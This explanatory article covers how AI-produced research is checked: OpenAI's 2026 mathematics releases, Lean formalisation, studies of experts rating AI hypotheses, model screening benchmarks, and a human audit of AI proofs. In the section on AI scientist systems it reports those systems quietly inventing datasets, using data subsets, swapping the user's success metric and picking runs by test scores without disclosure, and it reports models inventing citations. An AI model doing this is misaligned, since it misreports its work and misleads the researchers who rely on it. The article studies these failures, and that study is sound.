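# How people check research produced by AI: hypotheses, proofs, privacy guarantees and statistical results

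## Why does research done by AI need checking of its own?

AI systems now propose hypotheses, write proofs, design algorithms, run experiments and draft papers. Checking that work means finding out whether a result is correct and whether it is the result the paper claims. Scientists have long checked each other's work through refereeing, replication and, in parts of mathematics, proofs that a computer checks step by step. AI-produced research needs these checks too, but it arrives in much larger quantities and goes wrong in some ways that they tend to miss.

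The clearest example of how much research AI can produce comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. They fall into 372 families of results, roughly one for each open problem. A day later the company withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That left 719, which is the figure in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026).

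About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For the others, the repository carried a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The 42% appears to be a share of main results rather than manuscripts, because Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 Lean-verified manuscripts out of the 722, a little over a fifth. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted on 10 October that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also counted 14 further proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

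The manuscripts also depend on one another. One presents a 62-page proof to settle whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a referee would need to check those results too before vouching for the paper.

OpenAI chose to publish its results before people had checked them all. *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026) reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had recommended releasing results without waiting for humans to verify or even fully understand them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London backed the decision, arguing that people waste effort if they keep working towards a theorem that already has a proof. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the same panel as calling the release "the beginning,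 not the completion" of the work.

### Where an error can get in

Nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Other software, called AI scientist systems, uses language models to split the work into several stages, from hypothesis to written paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes four stages: generating a hypothesis, executing experiments, writing the paper and peer review. Systems differ in how much of this they automate. The first version of The AI Scientist covered all four stages, including a simulated review of its own manuscripts. Carl and Zochi, two systems built as assistants, stop at three checkpoints until a human expert has verified the output. Robin, which looks for candidate drugs, leaves the laboratory experiments to people.

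At the hypothesis stage, the system turns a user's prompt into an idea to test. The idea may be so vague that no result could disprove it, or it may be someone else's. Luo and colleagues mention documented cases of AI-written papers that reuse existing ideas without credit.

Much more can go wrong when an AI system carries out the research, because it picks data, writes code and decides how to measure success. Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They invented the task so that it could not have been in any language model's training data. Both systems occasionally generated synthetic datasets, or used only part of the data they had received, and did not report this in the finished paper. In some runs, a system replaced the measure of success that the user had specified with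 a different one.

The system also chooses which of its experiments to report before it writes the paper. Both systems made this choice using an internal score that had access to results on the final test, so they favoured runs that happened to do well there. The paper can then describe the chosen run accurately and still mislead readers, because they never learn of the others. Peer reviewers then judge the paper without knowing what it omits. In 2025, human reviewers accepted papers from such systems at workshops of the machine-learning conference ICLR and at the main ACL conference on language processing, though people had contributed to those papers to varying degrees.

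Stronger models now exist than the ones used in these 2025 systems, so the current rate of each error is unknown. Errors can still enter at the same points, because any system that runs an experiment has to choose data, code and a measure.

### Three kinds of claim

The right way to verify a paper depends on what it claims. Cory-Wright makes this point about whole disciplines in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, noting that physicists rely on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, while medicine needs clinical trials. For AI-produced work, sorting by the type of claim is more useful.

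A theorem is the clearest case. To verify one, someone has to confirm that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved, and that the conclusion is the one announced. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks the steps mechanically. The user writes the proof in a formal language, and the program rejects it if any step fails to follow. A proof that passes establishes that formal statement, whoever or whatever found it. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 families of results, but the thousands of failures don't weaken a proof that passes.

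A guarantee about an algorithm must hold for every possible run. Differential privacy, for example, sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. Verifying such a guarantee takes a proof that the algorithm as written stays within the limit for every possible dataset, and then evidence that the code does what the written algorithm does. Running the code can expose a violation but can't rule one out, because some inputs always go untested. Tests of ordinary code can miss errors for the same reason. Eigner and colleagues recount that when Liu, Xia, Wang and Zhang made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough in 2023, a substantial share of the AI-written solutions that had counted as correct failed.

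An empirical result is a statement about data from the world, for instance that a drug lowers blood pressure or that a new training method makes a model more accurate. No proof is available here. The best one can do is to show that the effect is too large to put down to chance and that it turns up again in fresh data. A few terms from statistics are unavoidable:

- A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were really no effect. Many fields treat a value below 0.05 as "significant".
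- In machine learning, developers fit a model on training data, use validation data to choose between versions of it, and keep test data back for a final measurement.
- Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) if no record carries information about another and all of them come from the same distribution. Several readings from one patient break the first condition. Pooling patients from two very different hospitals can break the second.

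Failed attempts do matter for empirical results. A system that tries enough analyses will eventually find one with a small p-value by luck, and readers can't tell from the p-value how many other analyses it tried.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Suppose a paper states that a drug lowered blood pressure among all 400 patients in a trial, but the analysis script, written by an AI system, dropped everyone who missed a follow-up visit. The script analyzes the remaining 310 patients and returns "p below 0.05". The arithmetic is right, and anyone who reruns the script will get the same answer. But the claim about all 400 patients hasn't been tested, and those who stopped coming may have been the ones who felt worse.

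Eigner and colleagues have names for the parts of this made-up example. The *claim* is what the author asserts, here the sentence about 400 patients. The *artefact* is what runs, here the script, though in other fields it may be a formal theorem or a simulation. The *verdict* is the tool's output about the artefact, such as "p below 0.05" or "proof accepted". A well-tested tool makes the verdict reliable as a statement about the artefact, but no tool guarantees that the artefact matches the claim. When the two mean the same thing, the artefact has statement fidelity.

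The same split occurs in the other kinds of claim. A formal theorem can fail to match the text it is supposed to translate, and a privacy test can run on a simplified copy of the algorithm instead of the actual one. This is much more worrying in some cases than in others. One of the October results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch. A reader has much more to compare in an analysis script with many data-cleaning steps.

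The distinction is older than AI, and a careless human analyst could drop the same 90 patients. But human analysts usually know what the script does because they wrote both it and the paper. With an AI system, there may be nobody who has read both. Eigner and colleagues base a checking procedure on this three-part distinction, in which a person makes decisions at fixed points.

### Old errors and newer ones

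Many of the errors in AI-produced research are familiar. Mathematicians have always made sign errors, and researchers have always been able to pick flattering datasets, let test data leak into training, or try analyses until one came out significant. AI mainly makes these errors more numerous. It also lets other papers build on them sooner. In the October 2026 release, two papers already depended on the faulty one by the time anyone outside the company could read it.

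Some other errors are more typical of language models. The best known is invented support, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or an appeal to a "standard lemma" that no one has proved. When a human author's argument is weak, the writing often turns vague at the difficult step, and experienced referees learn to slow down there. A language model can write a faulty step as confidently as the sound ones. This can mislead the model's developers too. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research-level questions posed by specialists. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that, after expert feedback, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were likely correct, but that an attempt it had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

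Language models also change the task in small ways without telling anyone. For example, a model may make up a dataset and not disclose it, which would be fraud if a person did it, as one more step towards finishing the job. Eigner and colleagues call such steps microdecisions and point out that most users never open the record where they appear.

AI systems also need not make the errors that human researchers are tempted to make. The two systems that Luo and colleagues studied avoided test datasets on which their own methods did well, although the team had expected that they might favor them. The systems tended to choose either the datasets with the strongest published scores or the first few on the list. Neither system looked at the test data during training, and there was no evidence that either deliberately chose measures to make its results look better. A referee who looks only for signs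 that an ambitious author tried to improve the results could therefore miss the undocumented subsample.

### Is checking now the bottleneck?

Cory-Wright argues that research done by AI needs checking of its own because AI can now produce candidate explanations faster than anyone can test them. For most of the history of science, good hypotheses were scarce and took time to produce. The ability to tell which ideas are correct is becoming scarce instead, because laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review are still slow and depend on human expertise.

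The average result in the October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For 372 families, that comes to roughly 1,100 hours, well under a working year for one person, not counting time spent on problems the model did not solve. Specialists would need far longer to referee the 719 research manuscripts. Eigner and colleagues expect that software will check most such results, if anything checks them at all, and that AI agents will increasingly run that software.

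AI can speed up checking too, as it clearly has in mathematics. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that correctness on problems like First Proof's "is hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how, six months later, an internal version of its Astra model solved ten open problems in those fields, using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total, and then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

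A model can formalise its own proofs without making the check circular, because a small, trusted program checks the result. A mistake by the model can make a correct theorem fail the check, but it cannot get a false formal statement through. People still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

Empirical research has nothing equivalent. An AI reviewer can rerun a script in minutes and compare it with the text, which would catch the 90 missing patients. But the reviewer is still a language model, and Eigner and colleagues warn that two AI systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. No reviewer of any kind can shorten a two-year clinical trial either. The bottleneck argument therefore seems much stronger for experiments than for theorems. A laboratory that receives a thousand plausible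 hypotheses and has the money to test ten must choose those ten before it has any results to check.

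## Can experts judge an AI-generated hypothesis before it is tested?

A laboratory choosing ten hypotheses from a thousand will normally ask experts which look promising. Reading a hypothesis takes minutes and testing it can take months, so even a rough ranking would be useful. Several teams have measured how accurate such rankings are, mostly using ideas from 2024 and 2025 language models.

The best-known early test is a blind comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The team recruited specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. 49 of them each wrote a research idea, and an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 5% remained after the team removed near-duplicates. The specialists and the agent used the same template,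 and a language model then rewrote every idea in one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal whether it came from a person or the agent.

Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews of research ideas from people and AI, without knowing which were which and before anyone had run the experiments. They scored the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ideas. They may also have found the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to settle that.

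### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A year later, the same three researchers published a sequel, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They gave 43 experts one idea each to carry out, 24 from the AI agent and 19 from people. Each expert chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it, without being told its source. Each then ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, which took 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

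The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after execution.

| Measure | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

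Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas then scored higher on all four, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their initial advantage.

Differences in execution probably explain little of the gap. The experts with AI ideas spent fewer hours on their projects (94 on average, against 113), and less effort could have lowered their scores. But reviewers rated the two groups almost identically on code quality and on how faithfully each project followed the original idea.

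The effectiveness row is the most useful because, before execution, that score was a forecast of how well the method would work. The forecast was about right on average for human ideas but nearly two points too high for AI ideas. Subtracting a point from every score would not have fixed this, because the error depended on who had written the idea, and reviewers couldn't tell who had. A plausible reason for the difference is that language models are very good at writing text that resembles a strong proposal, and a reader has little else to judge by. Even the novelty score fell by a point, although running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Reviewers who have a full paper seem to notice weaknesses that they miss in a proposal.

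The scores were also of little use for ranking ideas. On most measures, an idea's score before execution correlated only weakly with its score afterwards, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. These correlations are imprecise because each group had only about twenty ideas. Still, funding the AI proposals rated most exciting in this set would probably have gained a funder nothing.

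### Authors rate hypotheses about their own puzzles

The reviewers may not have known enough about each problem. Someone who has just written a paper on it ought to do better. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) consulted such researchers in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper and the relevant background, and the team discarded extracts that came too close to the paper's own answer.

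Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. The models ranged from small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1. Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Of about 112,000 scientists invited, 6,749 took part. Of those, 5,259 gave usable ratings, for a total of 25,139 sets.

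Average ratings for novelty and probable truth were near the middle of the scale in every field and lowest in social science. These scores are hard to interpret because the authors knew that the hypotheses came from AI and had no human ones to rate alongside them.

The closer a hypothesis came in meaning to the authors' own, the more probable and the less novel the authors thought it. Bao and colleagues measured closeness with a similarity score on which 1 means practically the same meaning. A rise of 0.1 went with ratings about a third of a point higher for probability and about a third of a point lower for novelty. This could be bias towards their own ideas, or it could be good judgement, since authors often have preliminary results that no model has seen, and their own hypothesis may be right. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right because nobody tested the hypotheses.

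When authors said which hypotheses they would pursue, they gave probable truth more than twice as much weight as novelty. Highly cited scientists rated the hypotheses about the same as everyone else did but were less willing to pursue any of them.

Someone who reads hypotheses one at a time also can't see which ones are missing. Bao and colleagues counted null hypotheses, meaning predictions that an effect is absent. In one of their examples, the question was how the political mix of a social media feed affects people's feelings towards the opposing party. The researchers predicted that six months of a different feed would change nothing, because partisan dislike comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan a person already was.

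Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of the papers, and nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed one, no model did. Null hypotheses are so rare that the models' shortage of them makes no difference for most papers. It matters more for a laboratory that takes all its research questions from a model, since it would seldom test whether a widely assumed effect exists.

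### The same idea a few weeks later

A score is also less useful if the same expert would give a different one next month. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas in their own field in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. In each round, six ideas came from AI and the seventh was a human-written control. The control was the same both times, and the participants did not know that it would come back.

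Test-retest reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree. Zhang and colleagues calculated it as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences rather than changes between the first and second ratings. It equals 1 if everyone repeats their score exactly and is close to 0 if the second score is unrelated to the first. For overall quality, rated from 0 to 10, it was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.76. A similar measure was 0.60 for originality and only 0.28 for clarity.

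The typical error of a single score was 1.585 points. A change between two scores includes the error in each, so it has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 1.585, or about 4.4 points, before one can be 95% confident that the person's opinion changed. If a researcher gives an idea 4 in March and 8 in April, measurement error alone could explain the difference.

There is only weak evidence that standards moved in one direction, as the word "drift" suggests. The second score was 0.44 points higher on average, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. The evidence that individual scores fluctuate is much stronger.

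Asking more people reduces fluctuation in the scores. If their errors are independent, the average of four scores has half the error of one. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the raters share. Si and colleagues averaged over dozens of ideas and many reviewers, and the forecasts for AI ideas were still almost two points too high.

Unstable ratings are also a problem for AI systems that learn from them. Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of scores and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in each person's score for the control idea. That correction is noisy because there was only one control idea per person, but without it the team would have reported progress.

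### Can a model do the screening?

Models could screen proposals far faster than a panel can, but in a test by Bao and colleagues their ratings agreed only weakly with those of human authors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research rated the same hypotheses as the authors, and the correlation with the authors' ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the authors often gave harsh ratings. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel. Gemini gave them 6.67 on average, compared with 4.36 for the human authors' hypotheses.

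A smaller model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In 62% to 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, depending on the measure, it picked the one that the scientist had rated higher; guessing would give 50%. Because the model predicts expert opinion, it will probably reproduce the experts' mistakes.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the narrower task of deciding whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They took 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference for 2022 to 2026 and removed the results, leaving the hypothesis and the experimental plan. Using the conference reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key, they counted 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound. They left out papers with scores in between.

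Ho and colleagues tested twelve models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini; Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro; two versions of Qwen 3.5; Llama 3.3 70B; and Kimi Linear 48B. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones, which the researchers call an optimism bias. When told to reject a proposal unless it was clearly rigorous, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best with the strict prompt, approving 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the unsound ones.

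To apply these rates to the laboratory, suppose that 200 of its 1,000 proposals are sound (the 200 is invented) and that it picks ten at random from those the model approves.

| Screening | Sound proposals left | Unsound proposals left | Sound ones among ten picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 2.0 |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 184 | 592 | 2.4 |
| Average model, strict prompt | 72 | 159 | 3.1 |
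| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 133 | 222 | 3.7 |

Even with the best of these screens, most of the money still goes to unsound experiments. But the screen nearly doubles the number of sound ones, which makes it worthwhile when an experiment costs far more than a prompt.

The answer key came from conference reviewers who had read the full papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their soundness scores. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, and single judgements of this kind are unreliable.

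Models catch blatant errors. When the team took 100 sound proposals and swapped in datasets and metrics from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. The model had more trouble giving due weight to ordinary flaws, including ones it had spotted. One proposal was for a speech-processing method that would need less computing power, but the plan didn't include measuring how much it used. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission, called it important, and approved the proposal anyway.

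Newer models are now available and may well do better. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught under 6% of the unsound proposals with the ordinary prompt, and its successor GPT-5.4 caught 65%. Google's models improved less, from 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5.4 also rejected a quarter of the sound proposals, so part of its gain came from being stricter in general.

### Checking hypotheses against later discoveries

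All these tests compare one opinion with another. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead compares hypotheses with findings published later. Its benchmark, TruthHypo, contains 2,024 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene, drawn from a database of relations between genes, chemicals and diseases that software extracted from biomedical papers. About two-thirds of the pairs have a relation that appears only in papers from 2024 onwards, and the rest have no recorded relation. The models had to say whether the relation was positive, negative or absent, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Any papers the team gave the models dated from before 2023.

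The team tested four models, all from 2024. GPT-4o was right 62% of the time from memory, and 67% with help from older papers and the database. Llama 3.1 8B was right 43% of the time from memory and did slightly worse with the same help. These figures are a poor guide to current models. They may also slightly understate the models' accuracy, because "no recorded relation" sometimes means only that nobody has looked for one.

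Xiong and colleagues also built a filter that may stay useful longer than the accuracy figures. It splits the reasoning behind a hypothesis into single claims, searches the older papers and the database for support, and scores the hypothesis by the share of claims that have support. GPT-4o-mini was right about 61% of the chemical–gene pairs overall, and about 73% of those on which its reasoning scored above 80%. The filter did less well on free-form hypotheses. When two experts compared 54 pairs, they picked the higher-scoring hypothesis as more likely to be true only 59% of the time.

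Such a filter can catch an invented premise, but it can't show that the conclusion is true, because a false hypothesis can rest on good premises. It may also penalise a correct but surprising hypothesis if little in the earlier literature supports it.

### What a plausibility review can filter

The laboratory can reasonably use human or AI readers to discard proposals with false premises or with measurements unrelated to the hypothesis. These readers will miss some flawed proposals that look fine on the page. One expert in the execution study found an assigned idea so vague that they could proceed only by inventing parts of the method, and the team had to drop the project. The idea had followed a detailed template with a step-by-step experiment plan, as had every other proposal in its collection.

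Experts can't tell from reading a proposal whether the predicted effect exists or how large it is, and their scores are too unreliable to justify funding the tenth-ranked proposal over the fortieth. Running small pilot experiments on many of the proposals that pass expert review is probably a better use of money than debating their ranking for longer, though the more hypotheses a laboratory tests, the more will appear to succeed by luck.

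## How do mathematicians check an AI-written proof?

Given enough time, a specialist can find out whether a theorem is true by reading a complete proof and the work it cites, without a pilot experiment. Referees are usually short of time, so they concentrate on the steps most likely to fail. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Shurui Liu (2026) describes how a referee first suspects a step, then checks whether it contains a real and fatal error.

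### Where a referee looks

Almost every proof uses theorems from earlier papers, and each theorem has conditions. For example, a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 must reach a maximum if the interval includes its endpoints. Without the endpoints, it may not. The function f(x) = x, for instance, gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. A proof that applies the theorem to the wrong kind of interval can still read well, so the referee has to check each condition against the cited paper. With AI-written proofs, the referee also has to confirm that the cited result exists. Nature reported that models in the second round of First Proof, in June 2026, made things up even when instructed to check their references.

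The order of "for every" and "there is" matters too. For every x with 0 ≤ x < 1, there is an n large enough that xⁿ is below 0.01. But no single n works for every x. For example, 0.9999ⁿ is still about 0.90 when n = 1,000. A swapped order is easy to miss in a long proof, because the author may fix a constant early on and let the quantity it depends on grow many pages later.

Checking the constants in a proof is tedious but informative. A referee who recomputes a constant by a different method and gets the same value has tested many of the steps that lead to it.

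The referee can check extreme cases more quickly, by setting n to 1 or a quantity to zero, or taking the empty set, and seeing whether the statement still holds. Human authors also get extreme cases wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated theorems from 50 papers in one of the field's leading journals into a formal language, then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for mistakes. Seven of the papers left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and the theorem as printed is false without it. The referees had evidently missed the omission or taken the assumption as understood.

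If a step still looks doubtful, the referee tries to build a counterexample, an object that satisfies the step's assumptions but not its conclusion. A single counterexample refutes the step. Failing to find one doesn't prove the step, but the attempt often helps the referee see why it is true.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI announced ten results by its Astra model on 1 August 2026, and there is a detailed public record of people checking them. People had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports on the ten chapters, using the record as of 27 August. In the principal results, they found no confirmed substantive error that had survived further scrutiny.

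How much that means depends on what the reviewers did, and the two authors sort the findings into four outcomes:

- A *confirmed error* is a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample that others can reproduce.
- An *unresolved gap* is a necessary step that the author has not justified well enough for someone else to check. It may still be true.
- An *expository omission* is a missing or compressed derivation that a reader can supply without changing the claim.
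- *Verification incomplete* means that the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge a step, or a result it relies on, either way.

The last outcome describes the review, not the proof, and keeps readers from assuming that a step was approved because the reviewer didn't mention it. Chapter 1, for instance, is about an upper limit on how densely spheres can fill space in many dimensions. One reviewer independently recalculated the constant that sets how fast this limit shrinks as dimensions are added, ½ log₂(2π/e), or about 0.6044, and got the same value. The reviewer also accepted that the argument was consistent, but did not claim to have rederived every estimate in it.

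A gap can be hard to tell from an omission until someone does the missing calculation. In chapter 10, the manuscript calls an optimization in one lemma "direct" and leaves out the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as an omission unless a later calculation reveals a problem. This seems a little generous, since a cautious referee would ask to see the calculation first.

### Chapter 6: an error that wasn't there

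In the games in Chapter 6, players share quantum entanglement and play many rounds at once. The chapter is about how quickly their chance of winning every round shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The proof takes a set D of rounds and assumes that the players have won all of them, an event written W_D. Wᵢ means winning round i, and W̄ᵢ, with a bar, means losing it. One lemma uses the condition that the average of P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) over the rounds outside D is greater than some number δ.

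Arguments of this type usually work as follows, taking δ = 0.1. If the average chance of losing a round outside D is above 10%, at least one of those rounds has a losing chance above 10%. Adding that round to D cuts the chance of winning every round in D by more than a tenth, and repeating the step lowers it further.

An early reviewer objected that the condition pointed the wrong way. The objection was correct for the formula the reviewer saw, but that formula was not in the manuscript. Software had dropped the bar when it extracted the text from the PDF, so the condition said that the average chance of *winning* was above 10%. Players who always win would satisfy that, and their chance of winning all the rounds in D would stay at 1 however many rounds the proof added.

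Sienicki and Sienicki had contributed to the chapter 6 review, and they withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset source. To their credit, they also kept the mistake and its explanation on record. Someone reading the typeset page would probably have noticed the bar, which suggests that at least part of the review was done from extracted text, perhaps with a language model's help. An objection that depends on a sign, an index or a bar should be checked against the original page before anyone calls it a confirmed error.

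### Chapter 8: two reviewers, two recommendations

Chapter 8 proves an inequality that Ehrhart conjectured. If a convex shape in n dimensions has its centre of mass at a point of the whole-number grid and no other grid point inside it, then its volume is at most (n+1)ⁿ/n!, which is 4.5 in the plane.

Neither reviewer found a confirmed error. One recommended minor revision. The other recommended major revision because several passages of analysis were too compressed to check fully. One of these passages relies on an approximation being *uniform*, meaning that the same small error bound holds at every point. An approximation can improve at every point without being uniform. For example, xⁿ approaches zero as n grows for every x between 0 and 1, but whatever n is, xⁿ is still close to 1 when x is close enough to 1. The reviewer who recommended major revision also wanted more detail on how the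 proof passes to a limit and on the conditions for using certain positivity results.

The reviewer offered no counterexample, so the right label is "verification incomplete, with possible gaps". An editor who averaged "minor" and "major" would lose the useful part of the report, which identifies the passages the authors need to expand. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this chapter the clearest priority for further checking.

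### What later papers can confirm

By the time of the audit, other mathematicians had begun to publish work related to the ten results. Such work may be better evidence than another favourable report, because whoever does it has to construct a working argument. How strongly it supports the original theorem depends on how the two are logically related.

Chapter 4 disproves a conjecture by Alain Connes. Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators from an infinite group, but the construction often loses information about the group. Connes conjectured that for a certain rigid class of groups it loses nothing, so that different groups always give different algebras. OpenAI's theorem gives infinitely many different groups in this class that all have the same algebra. S. Zhou, working independently at about the same time, constructed a single pair of different groups with the same algebra,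 which is enough to refute the conjecture. If OpenAI's proof turned out to be flawed, the conjecture would still be false, but the existence of the infinite family would again be unproved.

Chapter 7, on the closest vector problem, received stronger support. The problem is to find the point in a regular n-dimensional grid that is nearest a given target. By OpenAI's theorem, it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible. Z. Song later raised the factor to n^(1/8−ε), where ε can be any positive number, however small. To illustrate, when n = 1,000 the factors are about 1.02 and 2.4. Any method that always comes within a factor of 1.02 also comes within 2.4, so if the looser task is hard, the stricter one must be too. Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's, provided that both use the same definitions and complexity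 assumptions. Song also improved the chapter's second result, on finding the nearest codeword in an error-correcting code, from n^(1/200) to n^(1/4−ε).

A stronger theorem supports the AI-proved result only if the stronger theorem's own proof is sound. It is also a less independent check if that proof relies on the step in doubt.

A proof gets a different kind of support when other mathematicians reuse its method. Merely citing the theorem doesn't test it. Chapter 3 constructs a group that is not *sofic*, which means roughly that permutations of finite sets can't approximate it well. F. Fournier-Facio used the same technical criterion to produce another source of such groups, and G. Kun and A. Thom examined the mechanism and derived new examples. They would have had a good chance of noticing if the shared mechanism were broken. Their work gives less support to the parts of OpenAI's proof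 that they didn't need.

Some related work provides no evidence that the original proof is correct. For chapter 8, J. Liu worked out which shapes reach the maximum volume. This result complements OpenAI's inequality but doesn't address the passages that the critical reviewer questioned.

Several of these authors used AI. Zhou disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and J. Liu disclosed that generative AI had produced the main result. Their papers are independent of OpenAI's project, but related AI models might miss the same errors. This is less of a worry for Zhou's pair than it would be for a second favourable review, because a new construction gives referees something definite to check.

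### Why 18 reports are not 18 verifications

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the 18 reports did not come from 18 independent reviewers. Chapter 5 has three reports, and chapters 4, 6 and 9 have one each. Some reviewers worked through constants and lemmas, while others looked mainly at the overall structure, the exposition or the use of earlier literature.

The audit also divides the reports into those a person wrote with no disclosed AI contribution, those a person wrote with disclosed AI help, and AI-led analyses that a person then checked and took responsibility for. It doesn't give the number in each group, and it leaves a report unclassified where the archive has too little information. The project's assessment form, which includes a question about AI help, appeared only on 15 August, so some earlier reviewers may not have known what to disclose.

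The number of reviewers can be misleading when they use AI, because they may make the same errors of judgement. Suppose each of two reviewers has an even chance of missing a particular mistake. If they work independently, both miss it a quarter of the time. If both rely on the same model's reading of the same extracted text, both may miss it half the time, and the second report adds almost nothing.

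Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Liu reports that twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, a checking program that Liu helped write, then found an error that affected three places in the proof, even though the program was using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

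The audit's authors were also insiders. They disclose that they organized the review project, contributed reports to it and used generative AI in preparing the article. The assessment form came from Naturally Intelligent Systems, where one of them holds a chair. The audit is therefore not an outside certification, although none of this makes its findings wrong, and the underlying reports are public. It also doesn't estimate how often its reviewers miss errors, which one could measure by planting a few in the manuscripts.

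The favourable verdict is still believable, partly because all ten results also have Lean proofs. Reports this uneven would justify much less confidence in an AI-written proof that had no formal version.

### First Proof and the value of outside criticism

In February, OpenAI wrongly trusted its attempt at problem 2 of First Proof. It changed its mind within six days of posting the attempt, after reading the organizers' official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

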